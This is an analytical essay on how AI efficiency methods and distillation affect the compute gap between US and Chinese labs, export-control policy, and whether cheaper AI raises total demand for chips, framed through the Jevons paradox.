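Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, is the only method Ho finds that clearly favours compute-poor labs. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the research and training, so the compute-poor lab pays only for the output. Leading labs gain much less from distilling weaker rivals' models.

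DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in 2025 by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, from its R1 model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by factors of hundreds or more on MATH.

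There is less evidence on general ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain from distillation in that case. Another clue is that human judges preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model probably has several times fewer parameters. Overall, Ho estimates that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it, but he calls this a weak guess.

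A distilled model may also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. Reasoning usually also requires reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, and the smaller lab still has to pay for that. Because a student model depends on its teacher, distillation helps a lab approach the frontier but does little to help it move past the frontier.

Sources dispute how much of this Chinese labs have done. According to a later Just Security article, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Michael Kratsios,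 President Trump's technology adviser, distinguished such covert copying from ordinary distillation, which he called vital for making smaller and cheaper models.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the broadest accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.ai). According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance.

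If each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, 16 million exchanges would total 160 billion tokens. That is 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, but about 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training stage. Data on that scale could considerably improve the later stages of training, but it could not replace the rest of training. The American companies also compete with the labs they accuse, so they have an interest in attributing those labs' success to copying.

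DeepSeek's efficiency methods explain why its models' caches take up so little memory, since a lab cannot shrink a cache by training on Claude's answers. Anyone can run the published models and confirm how little memory the caches use. Distillation could explain why the models are so capable for the compute that went into them. Osmonbekov reports that the agencies think distillation allowed DeepSeek to understate V3's training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final run, so it could be accurate and still omit the value of a teacher model that another company paid to train.

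### The measured gaps

If adopting the efficiency methods had given compute-rich labs a large advantage, compute-poor labs might have fallen further behind since early 2025. Most researchers measure the gap as the time since the best models were only as good as the trailing labs' current ones.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has applied it to open-weight models and to Chinese models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a similar scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. In October, Lee and Barry presented a cybersecurity version of the ECI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

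| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
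| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The average lag in general ability rose from three months to four, while the lag in hacking fell and then settled near the top of AISI's range. The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so the apparent rise between July and October may not reflect a real change.

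The results also depend on the method. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the evidence no longer clearly shows that the older closed model is better. Requiring a higher score raises the lag from four months to six. Raschka's figure depends on the date it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open model had appeared. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

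It is uncertain even whether the lead is growing or shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, finds that open models' lag peaked at nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to two to three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 tests and finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out, a month after V3, and has grown since. It also puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models may therefore be further behind than most of these estimates suggest. The leading labs also have unreleased models, which would add to the gap.

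Some open-weight models come from labs with many chips. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024. The Chinese–American comparison better reflects differences in hardware, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

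### What a steady gap can hide

A steady lag might seem to show that adoption has not helped the leaders much. A simple model shows why it does not. If the leader has *R* times the follower's effective compute, and both grow by a factor *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag = log *R* / log *g* years.

Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of the compute in the largest training runs every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. Barnett cites an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives a *g* of 12, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 11.1 months behind. The table shows where the lag would settle after various changes.

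| Change | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11.1 months |
| Both labs adopt a method with a multiplier of 3 | 10 | 11.1 months |
| Only the leader has the method | 30 | 16.4 months |
| Only the follower gains a factor of 3, through distillation | 3.3 | 5.8 months |
| The leader has a secret method and the follower distils | 10 | 11.1 months |
| Efficiency improves 4 times a year for both labs instead of 3 | 10 | 10.0 months |

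The lag is 11.1 months whether the leader gained nothing, shared its gain, or gained a factor of 3 that the follower cancelled out through distillation. Only the third case would support the claim that adoption gives the leaders a boost of their own, and the lag alone is not enough to show which case occurred.

Faster progress for everyone shortens the lag, because the follower makes up the same ratio in less time. So if progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the leader's advantage must have grown. In the example, if *g* were 16 and the lag were still 11.1 months, the advantage would be about 13. Something like this may have happened. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points at the newer pace and 3.5 at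 the older one.

The same formula converts the measured lags into rough estimates of the advantage in effective compute. At a *g* of 12, a three-month lag implies an advantage of 1.9 times, and a seven-month lag implies 4.3 times. Both are well below ten, so either the hardware gap in training is smaller than tenfold or Chinese labs have an extra multiplier of about 2 to 5. The second possibility fits Ho's guess about distillation. But the lag of eight to ten months on the private tests implies an advantage of 5 to 8 times, which leaves much less for distillation to explain.

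Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against GPT-5's 150.0. If efficiency improves threefold a year, ordinary progress in that time would account for only about a 1.7-fold difference in compute. The rest of the gap would have to come from distillation, unusually good methods, training aimed at popular tests, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

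Capability scores also don't measure some of the benefits leading labs get from adopting efficiency methods. A lab can use the savings to cut prices or serve more customers, as OpenAI's price cuts suggest, and neither raises its best model's score.

### Implications for export controls

If efficiency methods help everyone in proportion, hardware still determines who leads, and restricting chips keeps Chinese labs behind. Amodei and Heim make this case for the controls. The access effect limits what the controls can achieve, because a follower eventually reaches any given capability with the chips it has. The controls can still delay followers, and Pilz and colleagues urge governments to use the extra time to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities, for example by building defences against harmful models.

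Barnett concludes that chip controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better algorithms in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware to develop them. This conclusion is compatible with the case for controls, since they can still limit how large a model a Chinese lab trains with a new method and how many people can use that model. If scarcity encourages such inventions, tighter controls might lead to more published methods for American labs to use.

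If distillation is what keeps Chinese labs close to the leading labs, restricting chips leaves open their cheapest way to keep up. The US government has begun to treat access to models as a separate problem. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports a tougher response, describes an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. The leading labs could also reserve their best models for selected customers or for themselves. That would make it harder for rivals to distill those models, but the labs would lose the revenue from selling access more widely.

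The lag measured so far is weak evidence of whether the controls will work in future. Ho tentatively thinks the overall compute gap has not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap has not either. He thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. He is much less certain about the gap after that, since it depends on smuggling, rented chips and China's own factories. He also expects the leading labs to use their extra hardware to run more AI systems as researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

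## Why might cheaper AI raise total demand for compute?

Efficiency methods could change how many chips the world buys even if they leave the gap between labs unchanged. On 27 January 2025, investors sold shares in Nvidia and other suppliers of AI data centres because they concluded that DeepSeek's cheap models would reduce demand for chips. Technology executives replied that lower prices would increase AI use so much that demand for chips would grow. Either outcome is possible in theory. For running models, the result depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and for training, on how much more a better model is worth to the lab that builds it.

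### The sell-off of 27 January 2025

DeepSeek had launched R1 a week earlier, and by that Monday its free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. Nvidia's shares fell just under 17%, to $118.42. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, put the loss in market value at $593 billion, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. Bloomberg, in a report published by The Edge Singapore, put it at $589 billion. The previous record, a loss of about $279 billion in September 2024, was also Nvidia's.

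Shares in other data-centre suppliers fell by similar or larger amounts. Broadcom and Marvell, which design chips, fell 17.4% and 19.1%. Vertiv, which builds data-centre infrastructure, fell 29.9%, and the power company Vistra fell 28.3%. Alphabet and Microsoft, which buy AI chips in huge numbers, fell only 4.2% and 2.1%. Their many other businesses may explain part of the difference, but the pattern suggests that investors feared lower spending on data centres more than Chinese competition with American AI products. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's approach could reduce the need for chips, power and large data centres.

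A few days earlier, on 24 January, the Brooklyn blogger Jeffrey Emanuel had posted a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia's shares, partly because of DeepSeek. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, reports that only 35 people read the post the next day. Then two well-known investors shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers.

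*Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win* (Rogelberg, 2025) contrasts DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 with the $100 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-4. If DeepSeek's methods cut the compute needed for such a model 18-fold, and every lab could copy them from DeepSeek's papers, the industry would have to produce 18 times as much AI just to keep its existing chips busy.

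Even a much smaller effect could hurt Nvidia's shareholders. The shares had risen about ninefold in two years and cost 56 times the company's earnings. That price made sense only if sales kept growing fast, so shareholders could lose money even if demand for chips kept rising.

### What the $5.576 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the $5.576 million by pricing 2.788 million H800 hours at $2 each. The main training stage cost $5.328 million, extending the model's context to 128,000 tokens cost $238,000, and the later training that turns a base model into an assistant cost $10,000. The total covers only this final run and leaves out R1's extra training, which Amodei thinks was probably very cheap.

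Comparing the cost of one training run with another company's whole budget greatly exaggerates the saving. Amodei estimates that the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly owned cost about $1 billion, roughly 180 times as much as the final training run of its V3 model. It is fairer to compare two final runs. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. Although that was 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote, Sonnet was still much better than V3 at some tasks, such as real-world coding.

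Amodei argued that V3 was merely on trend. He expected an equally good model to be three to four times cheaper by the time V3 appeared, and he judged that V3 trailed the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute. By those estimates, a training run that cost an eighth as much as theirs would have been normal. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling.

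V3 was therefore weak evidence of a sudden drop in the compute AI requires, but the bearish argument could still apply to the whole trend. If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold every year, demand for chips will shrink unless AI use, or the quality buyers want, rises fast enough to compensate.

### Jevons's argument about coal

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the sell-off the same day by writing on social media, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) calls the post a happy spin on bad news for technology shares, while Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) treats it as a serious economic claim about the future of AI.

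Nadella had a reason to reassure investors, since Microsoft was about to report quarterly results and Fortune (2025) expected questions about the company's AI spending. Bank of America analysts made a similar argument to clients, predicting that businesses would adopt AI faster as it became smarter and cheaper. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* disputed this use of the Jevons paradox.

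The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the original argument in *The Coal Question* (1865). He thought Britain, whose industry ran on coal, would use up its reserves sooner if engines and furnaces became more efficient, though some writers hoped the reserves would last longer. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, he reasoned, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts investment. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. Growth in one industry also stimulates others that burn coal.

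Jevons's most striking example came from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds. Their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have been making over 30 times as much iron. Steam engines became ten to fifteen times as efficient in less than a century, as they spread from pumping out mines to driving factories, trains and ships. By contrast, Thomas Savery's early engine needed so much coal that it was too expensive to run, so it hardly added to demand for coal.

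Jevons did not apply the argument to household fires, which burned about a third of Britain's coal. He thought most of the coal saved there would stay in the ground for later generations, because demand for warm rooms could not grow thirtyfold the way demand for iron could.

Jevons meant this as a warning that Britain would run out of cheap coal, while Nadella presented it as good news. Jevons also doubted that better engines would preserve Britain's industrial advantage, because foreign competitors could adopt them just as easily. DeepSeek's competitors can likewise adopt the efficiency methods it publishes.

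### When efficiency raises the use of compute

A short calculation gives the condition for Jevons's result. Let *e* be the amount of AI service, such as answers of a certain quality, that one unit of compute produces, and let *c* be the cost of that unit. If competition keeps the price of the service equal to the cost of its compute, the price is

*p* = *c* / *e*

The price elasticity of demand, *s*, measures how strongly buyers respond to this price. A 1% fall in price raises use by about *s*%. If *s* is constant and *k* represents the size of the market, people use

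*A* = *k* *p*⁻ˢ

The compute required is this amount divided by *e*:

*X* = *A* / *e* = *k* (*c* / *e*)⁻ˢ / *e* = *k* *c*⁻ˢ *e*ˢ⁻¹

Compute therefore rises with efficiency only if *s* is greater than 1. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its original level. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. Doubling efficiency would halve compute if use stayed the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, it saves only 29%, so the rebound is 41%.

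| Price elasticity | Use after efficiency doubles | Compute after efficiency doubles | Rebound from doubling | Compute after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 183% | 3.16 |

The formula gives an elasticity of about 3 for Jevons's Scottish figures, but it assumes that the size of the market, *k*, stayed the same. Britain was also building railways and steamships in those decades, which would have raised the demand for iron at any price. Similarly, if *k* grows fast enough for AI, total compute rises even when the elasticity is below 1 and efficiency gains are slowing its growth.

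Compute is also only part of what customers pay for. Suppose it makes up half the price of an AI service, with the rest going to salaries, sales and other costs. Doubling efficiency then lowers the price by a quarter instead of a half. At an elasticity of 1.5, use rises by 54%, but each use needs half as much compute, so total compute falls to 0.77 of its former level. The elasticity would have to exceed about 2.4 for total compute to rise.

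Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to efficiency. According to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, DeepSeek planned to charge other companies less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude. Some of that difference may have been Anthropic's profit margin. If a rival's low prices force a company to accept a smaller margin, its customers use more AI and each answer still takes as much compute as before, so total compute rises at any elasticity above zero. Cheap Chinese models could increase demand for chips through competition alone, even if their efficiency reduced it.

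Cheaper AI can also increase the compute used for each question. A person who asks 20 questions a day may not ask 40 when the price halves, so demand for answers could have a low elasticity. But Fortune (2025) pointed out on the day of the sell-off that reasoning models such as R1 give better answers when they use more compute on each question. If the compute needed for each token halves and the provider lets the model use four times as many tokens per question, total compute doubles even though the number of questions stays the same. Demand for tokens can therefore be much more elastic than demand for answers.

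### How much compute a lab buys for training

A lab that trains a model isn't responding to the price of an answer. It decides how much to spend by weighing the cost of compute against the value of a better model. Suppose it chooses an amount of compute *C* to maximise

*V*(*mC*) − *cC*

where *m* is the compute multiplier, *mC* is effective compute, and *V* is the value of the resulting model. The lab keeps buying until one more unit of compute adds exactly as much value as it costs:

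*m* *V*′(*mC*) = *c*

Here *V*′ is the value of one more unit of effective compute. A higher multiplier gets more effective compute from each chip, but it also gives the lab more effective compute to begin with, so each further unit adds less value. If doubling effective compute reduces the value of a further unit by less than half, doubling the multiplier leads the lab to buy more compute; if it reduces that value by more than half, the lab buys less.

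With a power function, *V*(*mC*) = *a*(*mC*)ᵇ, the lab always buys more. Here *b* is between 0 and 1, and the condition becomes

*abm*ᵇ*C*ᵇ⁻¹ = *c*

which makes *C* proportional to *m* raised to the power *b* / (1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.5, doubling the multiplier doubles the compute the lab buys, and its effective compute quadruples.

If value is logarithmic, the multiplier makes no difference to spending:

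*V*(*mC*) = *a* ln(*mC*) = *a* ln *m* + *a* ln *C*

The multiplier adds *a* ln *m* whatever *C* is, so the lab still buys *C* = *a* / *c* and gets a better model for the same money.

Value might also approach a ceiling, for instance if a model became good enough for everything its customers wanted. One function with this shape is *V*(*mC*) = *a*(1 − exp(−*mC* / *E*₀)), where *a* is the ceiling and *E*₀ sets how quickly value approaches it. The lab then buys

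*C* = (*E*₀ / *m*) ln(*ma* / *cE*₀)

More efficient methods lead a lab to buy more chips if it is still far from the most value it could get from compute. If it is already close to that limit, they lead it to buy fewer, because it can get almost all the available value with fewer chips.

| How value depends on effective compute | Compute the lab buys after the multiplier doubles |
|---|---|
| Power function, *b* = 0.5 | 2.00 times as much |
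| Power function, *b* = 0.3 | 1.35 times |
| Logarithmic | The same |
| Ceiling, lab starts at 33% of the maximum value | 1.35 times |
| Ceiling, lab starts at 90% of the maximum value | 0.65 times |

Amodei's January 2025 essay describes both of the first two kinds of lab. He writes that efficiency gains usually lead companies to "spend more, not less" on training, which fits the power function. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that companies use the savings to train smarter models for the cost they had already planned, which fits the logarithmic function.

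His example of how models improve shows what the stronger claim requires. He imagines a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40%, and a $100 million model that solves 60%. If a model's value is proportional to its score, this is the logarithmic case and spending stays the same. If every further 20 points doubles the value, the relationship is a power function with a *b* of about 0.3, and doubling the multiplier raises compute by about 35%.

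Amodei believes that value rises steeply with compute, since a tenfold increase might raise a model's skill from an undergraduate's to a PhD's. As evidence, he points out that companies kept spending more on training while the cost of any given capability fell. That trend is compatible with his explanation, but companies might instead have spent more because early chatbots had convinced investors that there was a market.

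A limited budget can also hold a lab's spending constant. Amodei writes that only a company's financial resources limit its spending on smarter models. A lab that already spends every dollar it can raise will buy the same amount of compute after an efficiency gain, unless a better model brings in more revenue or investment.

A shortage of chips has the same effect on a compute-poor lab, and total demand then affects which lab leads. Suppose that two labs adopt a method with a multiplier of 3, that *b* is 0.5, and that only the larger lab can buy more chips. The larger lab triples its compute, so its effective compute grows ninefold. The smaller lab's effective compute only triples, so a tenfold gap becomes thirtyfold. If value grew logarithmically with effective compute, the larger lab would buy no more chips and the gap would stay tenfold.

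### Computing's share of the economy

In an essay written soon after the sell-off, Epoch AI also predicted that better algorithms would raise spending on AI compute, but it called the Jevons paradox a misleading basis for that prediction. People don't necessarily consume more of a resource when they use it more efficiently. For example, using water more efficiently has often increased total consumption, but better fuel economy has mostly saved drivers money.

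Epoch AI bases its argument on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. If this elasticity is σ, a 1% fall in AI's relative price raises the amount of AI people buy, relative to other goods, by about σ%. Spending on AI relative to everything else is then proportional to

*p*¹⁻σ

When σ is greater than 1, a lower price raises AI's share of spending, and economists call AI a gross substitute for other goods. When σ is less than 1, a lower price reduces that share, and AI is a gross complement. Halving the price multiplies spending on AI relative to other goods by 1.41 if σ is 1.5 and by 0.71 if σ is 0.5. The earlier calculation for compute gave the same figures because σ and *s* are almost equal for a good that makes up a tiny share of the economy.

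This approach can be applied to the history of computers. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000. It fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% at the time of Epoch AI's analysis. Epoch AI concludes that computing was a gross substitute in its early decades and has since become a gross complement.

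Mobile phones show how that might happen. While most people had no phone, cheaper and better phones brought in new buyers. Once almost everyone had one, a lower price gave people little reason to buy another, since they could only use one at a time. The year 2000 was also the peak of an investment boom, so part of the later fall may have been a correction of overspending. But the share stayed lower for the next 25 years, so the crash alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

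People can use more computing even when spending on it falls as a share of GDP. In the formula for *X*, a lower chip cost *c* always increases compute use if the elasticity *s* is above zero. Efficiency methods don't always do so, because they also reduce the compute needed for each answer. Nvidia's revenue depends on how much customers spend on chips. Spending on compute, *cX*, is proportional to (*c* / *e*)¹⁻ˢ, so better hardware or algorithms raise it only if *s* is greater than 1.

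Epoch AI points out that spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. It argues that this contradicts the idea that better algorithms always reduce investment. Any reduction in spending caused by better algorithms was evidently small enough for other factors to offset. But the evidence does not show that algorithms caused the rise, since models also gained new abilities and customers over the same years.

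The effect on demand also depends on the type of method. Epoch AI expects multi-head latent attention and DeepSeek's improvements to mixture-of-experts to keep helping at larger scales than anyone had yet tried, which gives labs a reason to attempt larger training runs. Distillation does less to encourage spending at the frontier.

Epoch AI's prediction also depends on how useful AI becomes. If AI had stalled at the level of early 2025 chatbots, nearly everyone would eventually have had a good enough one. Halving the compute for each answer would then mainly have reduced total compute, as with phones. But if AI can do most people's jobs, companies can move money from wages to compute. Wages and other payments to workers make up about 60% of US GDP, so spending on computing hardware could rise 100-fold from 0.6% of GDP before it matched those payments. The 100-fold increase is a rough ceiling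 for a world where AI can replace workers at every task. It does not estimate how buyers respond to a given fall in price.

### What studies of energy find

Jevons's claim about coal has been disputed since he made it. In the model of demand above, the rebound from a small gain in efficiency equals the price elasticity, so at an elasticity of 0.3, extra use cancels about 30% of the expected saving. A Jevons paradox requires a rebound of more than 100%, which energy economists call backfire. Epoch AI warns that most empirical studies of modern energy use find a rebound below 100%, so efficiency gains usually reduce consumption.

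When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more. *The rebound effect in road transport*, which combines 1,138 estimates from 76 studies, finds that this extra travel cancels about 12% of the expected fuel saving in the short run and 32% in the long run. People need time to change where they live and work or what car they own, so early measurements can understate the response. Businesses may also respond slowly to cheaper AI if they have to reorganise their work around it.

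These figures cover only the direct effect. Drivers who save money on fuel also spend it on other things that take energy to produce, and cheaper transport helps the whole economy grow. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies that try to include such effects, 21 using computer models of a whole economy and 12 using other methods. Most put the total rebound at 50% or more, and the review concludes that it may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

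Some estimates are higher. In an earlier survey, Stern (2020) found mixed results overall, but noted that some recent studies of whole economies estimated a rebound of around 100%. He says more research is needed to confirm these estimates, and that theory does little to narrow the range of possible rebound sizes. The energy literature therefore supports a large rebound, though most of it does not show an increase in total use like the one Nadella predicted for AI.

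Energy may also be a poor guide to demand for AI. Drivers in rich countries already travel about as much as they want to, so cheaper fuel has a limited effect on how much they drive. Jevons was writing about the steam engine when it was a younger technology. He described steam ploughs as only slightly too expensive to compete with horses, and expected a more efficient engine to make them common. AI in early 2025 was at a similar stage, because there were many tasks it could not yet do well or cheaply enough. A fall in cost that makes a new use affordable can raise demand far more than the same fall would in a mature market.

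Rising consumption alone does not prove a Jevons paradox. According to Brockway and colleagues, energy use per dollar of world GDP fell by an average of 1.2% a year between 1971 and 2018, while total energy use grew by 1.8% a year. If the rebound effect offset about 60% of the expected energy savings, the world would have used even more energy without the efficiency gains, and consumption grew mainly because the economy did.

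## Has compute demand risen since January 2025, and did efficiency cause it?

Demand for compute has grown quickly since January 2025, so investors who sold Nvidia's shares expecting it to sell fewer chips were wrong about the next two years. Showing that efficiency caused the growth is much harder, because AI also became more capable over the same period, and the best direct estimate of how strongly AI users respond to prices is close to the level at which efficiency leaves total compute unchanged.

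### Spending, chips and tokens

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of their total for all of 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. By the third quarter of 2025, they were spending at an annual rate of roughly $460 billion. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and several have told investors to expect more in 2027.

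These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. The totals also leave out money that outside investors put into data centres. Meta is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the finished buildings.

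Chip sales are a more direct measure. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company expects its total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion that quarter to about $130 billion in the next. The table adds estimates from Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*.

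| Measure | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | 1.8 times |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 2.1 times |
| Computing capacity in 8-bit operations | 2.6 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |

Capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing capacity because it also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

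Public figures on token use are patchier. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that daily traffic on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, had grown from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion by April 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens between January and early December 2025, or roughly 300 billion a day. Part of this growth came from OpenRouter winning customers who might otherwise have used the same models elsewhere.

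Tokens are also a poor measure of compute, because models differ so much in size. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 50 times as many parameters for each input token as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If customers switched from the Llama model to the DeepSeek one, their token use could grow tenfold while their compute use fell.

### How far prices have fallen

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that this is six times as fast as the cost of computing has fallen. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from Epoch AI. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series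 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question.

Not every customer benefits from such a large fall. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's series tracks the lowest price available at each moment for a given level of performance, not the average price of AI. If one new model matches last year's best score at a tenth of the price, the series drops by 90% even if nobody switches to that model.

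*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures prices across the whole market instead. It estimates how list prices vary with capability across 500 models, then calculates what a model of fixed capability would have cost in each month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at fixed capability fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%). Nearly all of the decline came from new models, because developers rarely changed the prices of existing ones. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 was among the models that entered the index that February.

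Prices in Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, since cheaper tokens may not make a task cheaper if the model uses more of them. But the task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they cannot be used to test Roodman's result.

Both approaches depend on benchmark scores, and a model may score well because its training data included the questions. When Zhu left out six tests that showed signs of this problem, the estimated fall in prices became much smaller under two of the study's three statistical methods.

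### Why rising spending does not prove a Jevons effect

Estimating a price elasticity of demand from these figures requires some assumptions. Suppose that spending on AI services grew 2.1-fold in a year, like Nvidia's data-centre revenue, while their price fell 13-fold. Customers would then have used about 27 times as much AI. If the lower price were the only reason, the elasticity would be about 1.3, above the threshold of 1 for a Jevons paradox.

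But other things probably increased demand too. In the demand formula introduced with Jevons's argument, *p* is the price of the service, *s* is the elasticity, and *k* stands for the size of the market, which includes every influence other than price. Total spending is

*pA* = *k* *p*¹⁻ˢ

A single observed rise in spending is not enough to determine both *k* and *s*. The table shows how much *k* must have grown to produce a 2.1-fold rise under each of the two estimates of the price decline.

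| Price elasticity | Growth in *k* if prices fell 13-fold | Growth in *k* if prices fell by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.8 | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.3 | 1.0 times | 1.8 times |

Every row is consistent with the same doubling of spending. In the first row, the 13-fold fall in price would have cut spending by 72% on its own, but other causes more than offset that cut. In that case, demand for chips would have grown in spite of efficiency, as world energy use did.

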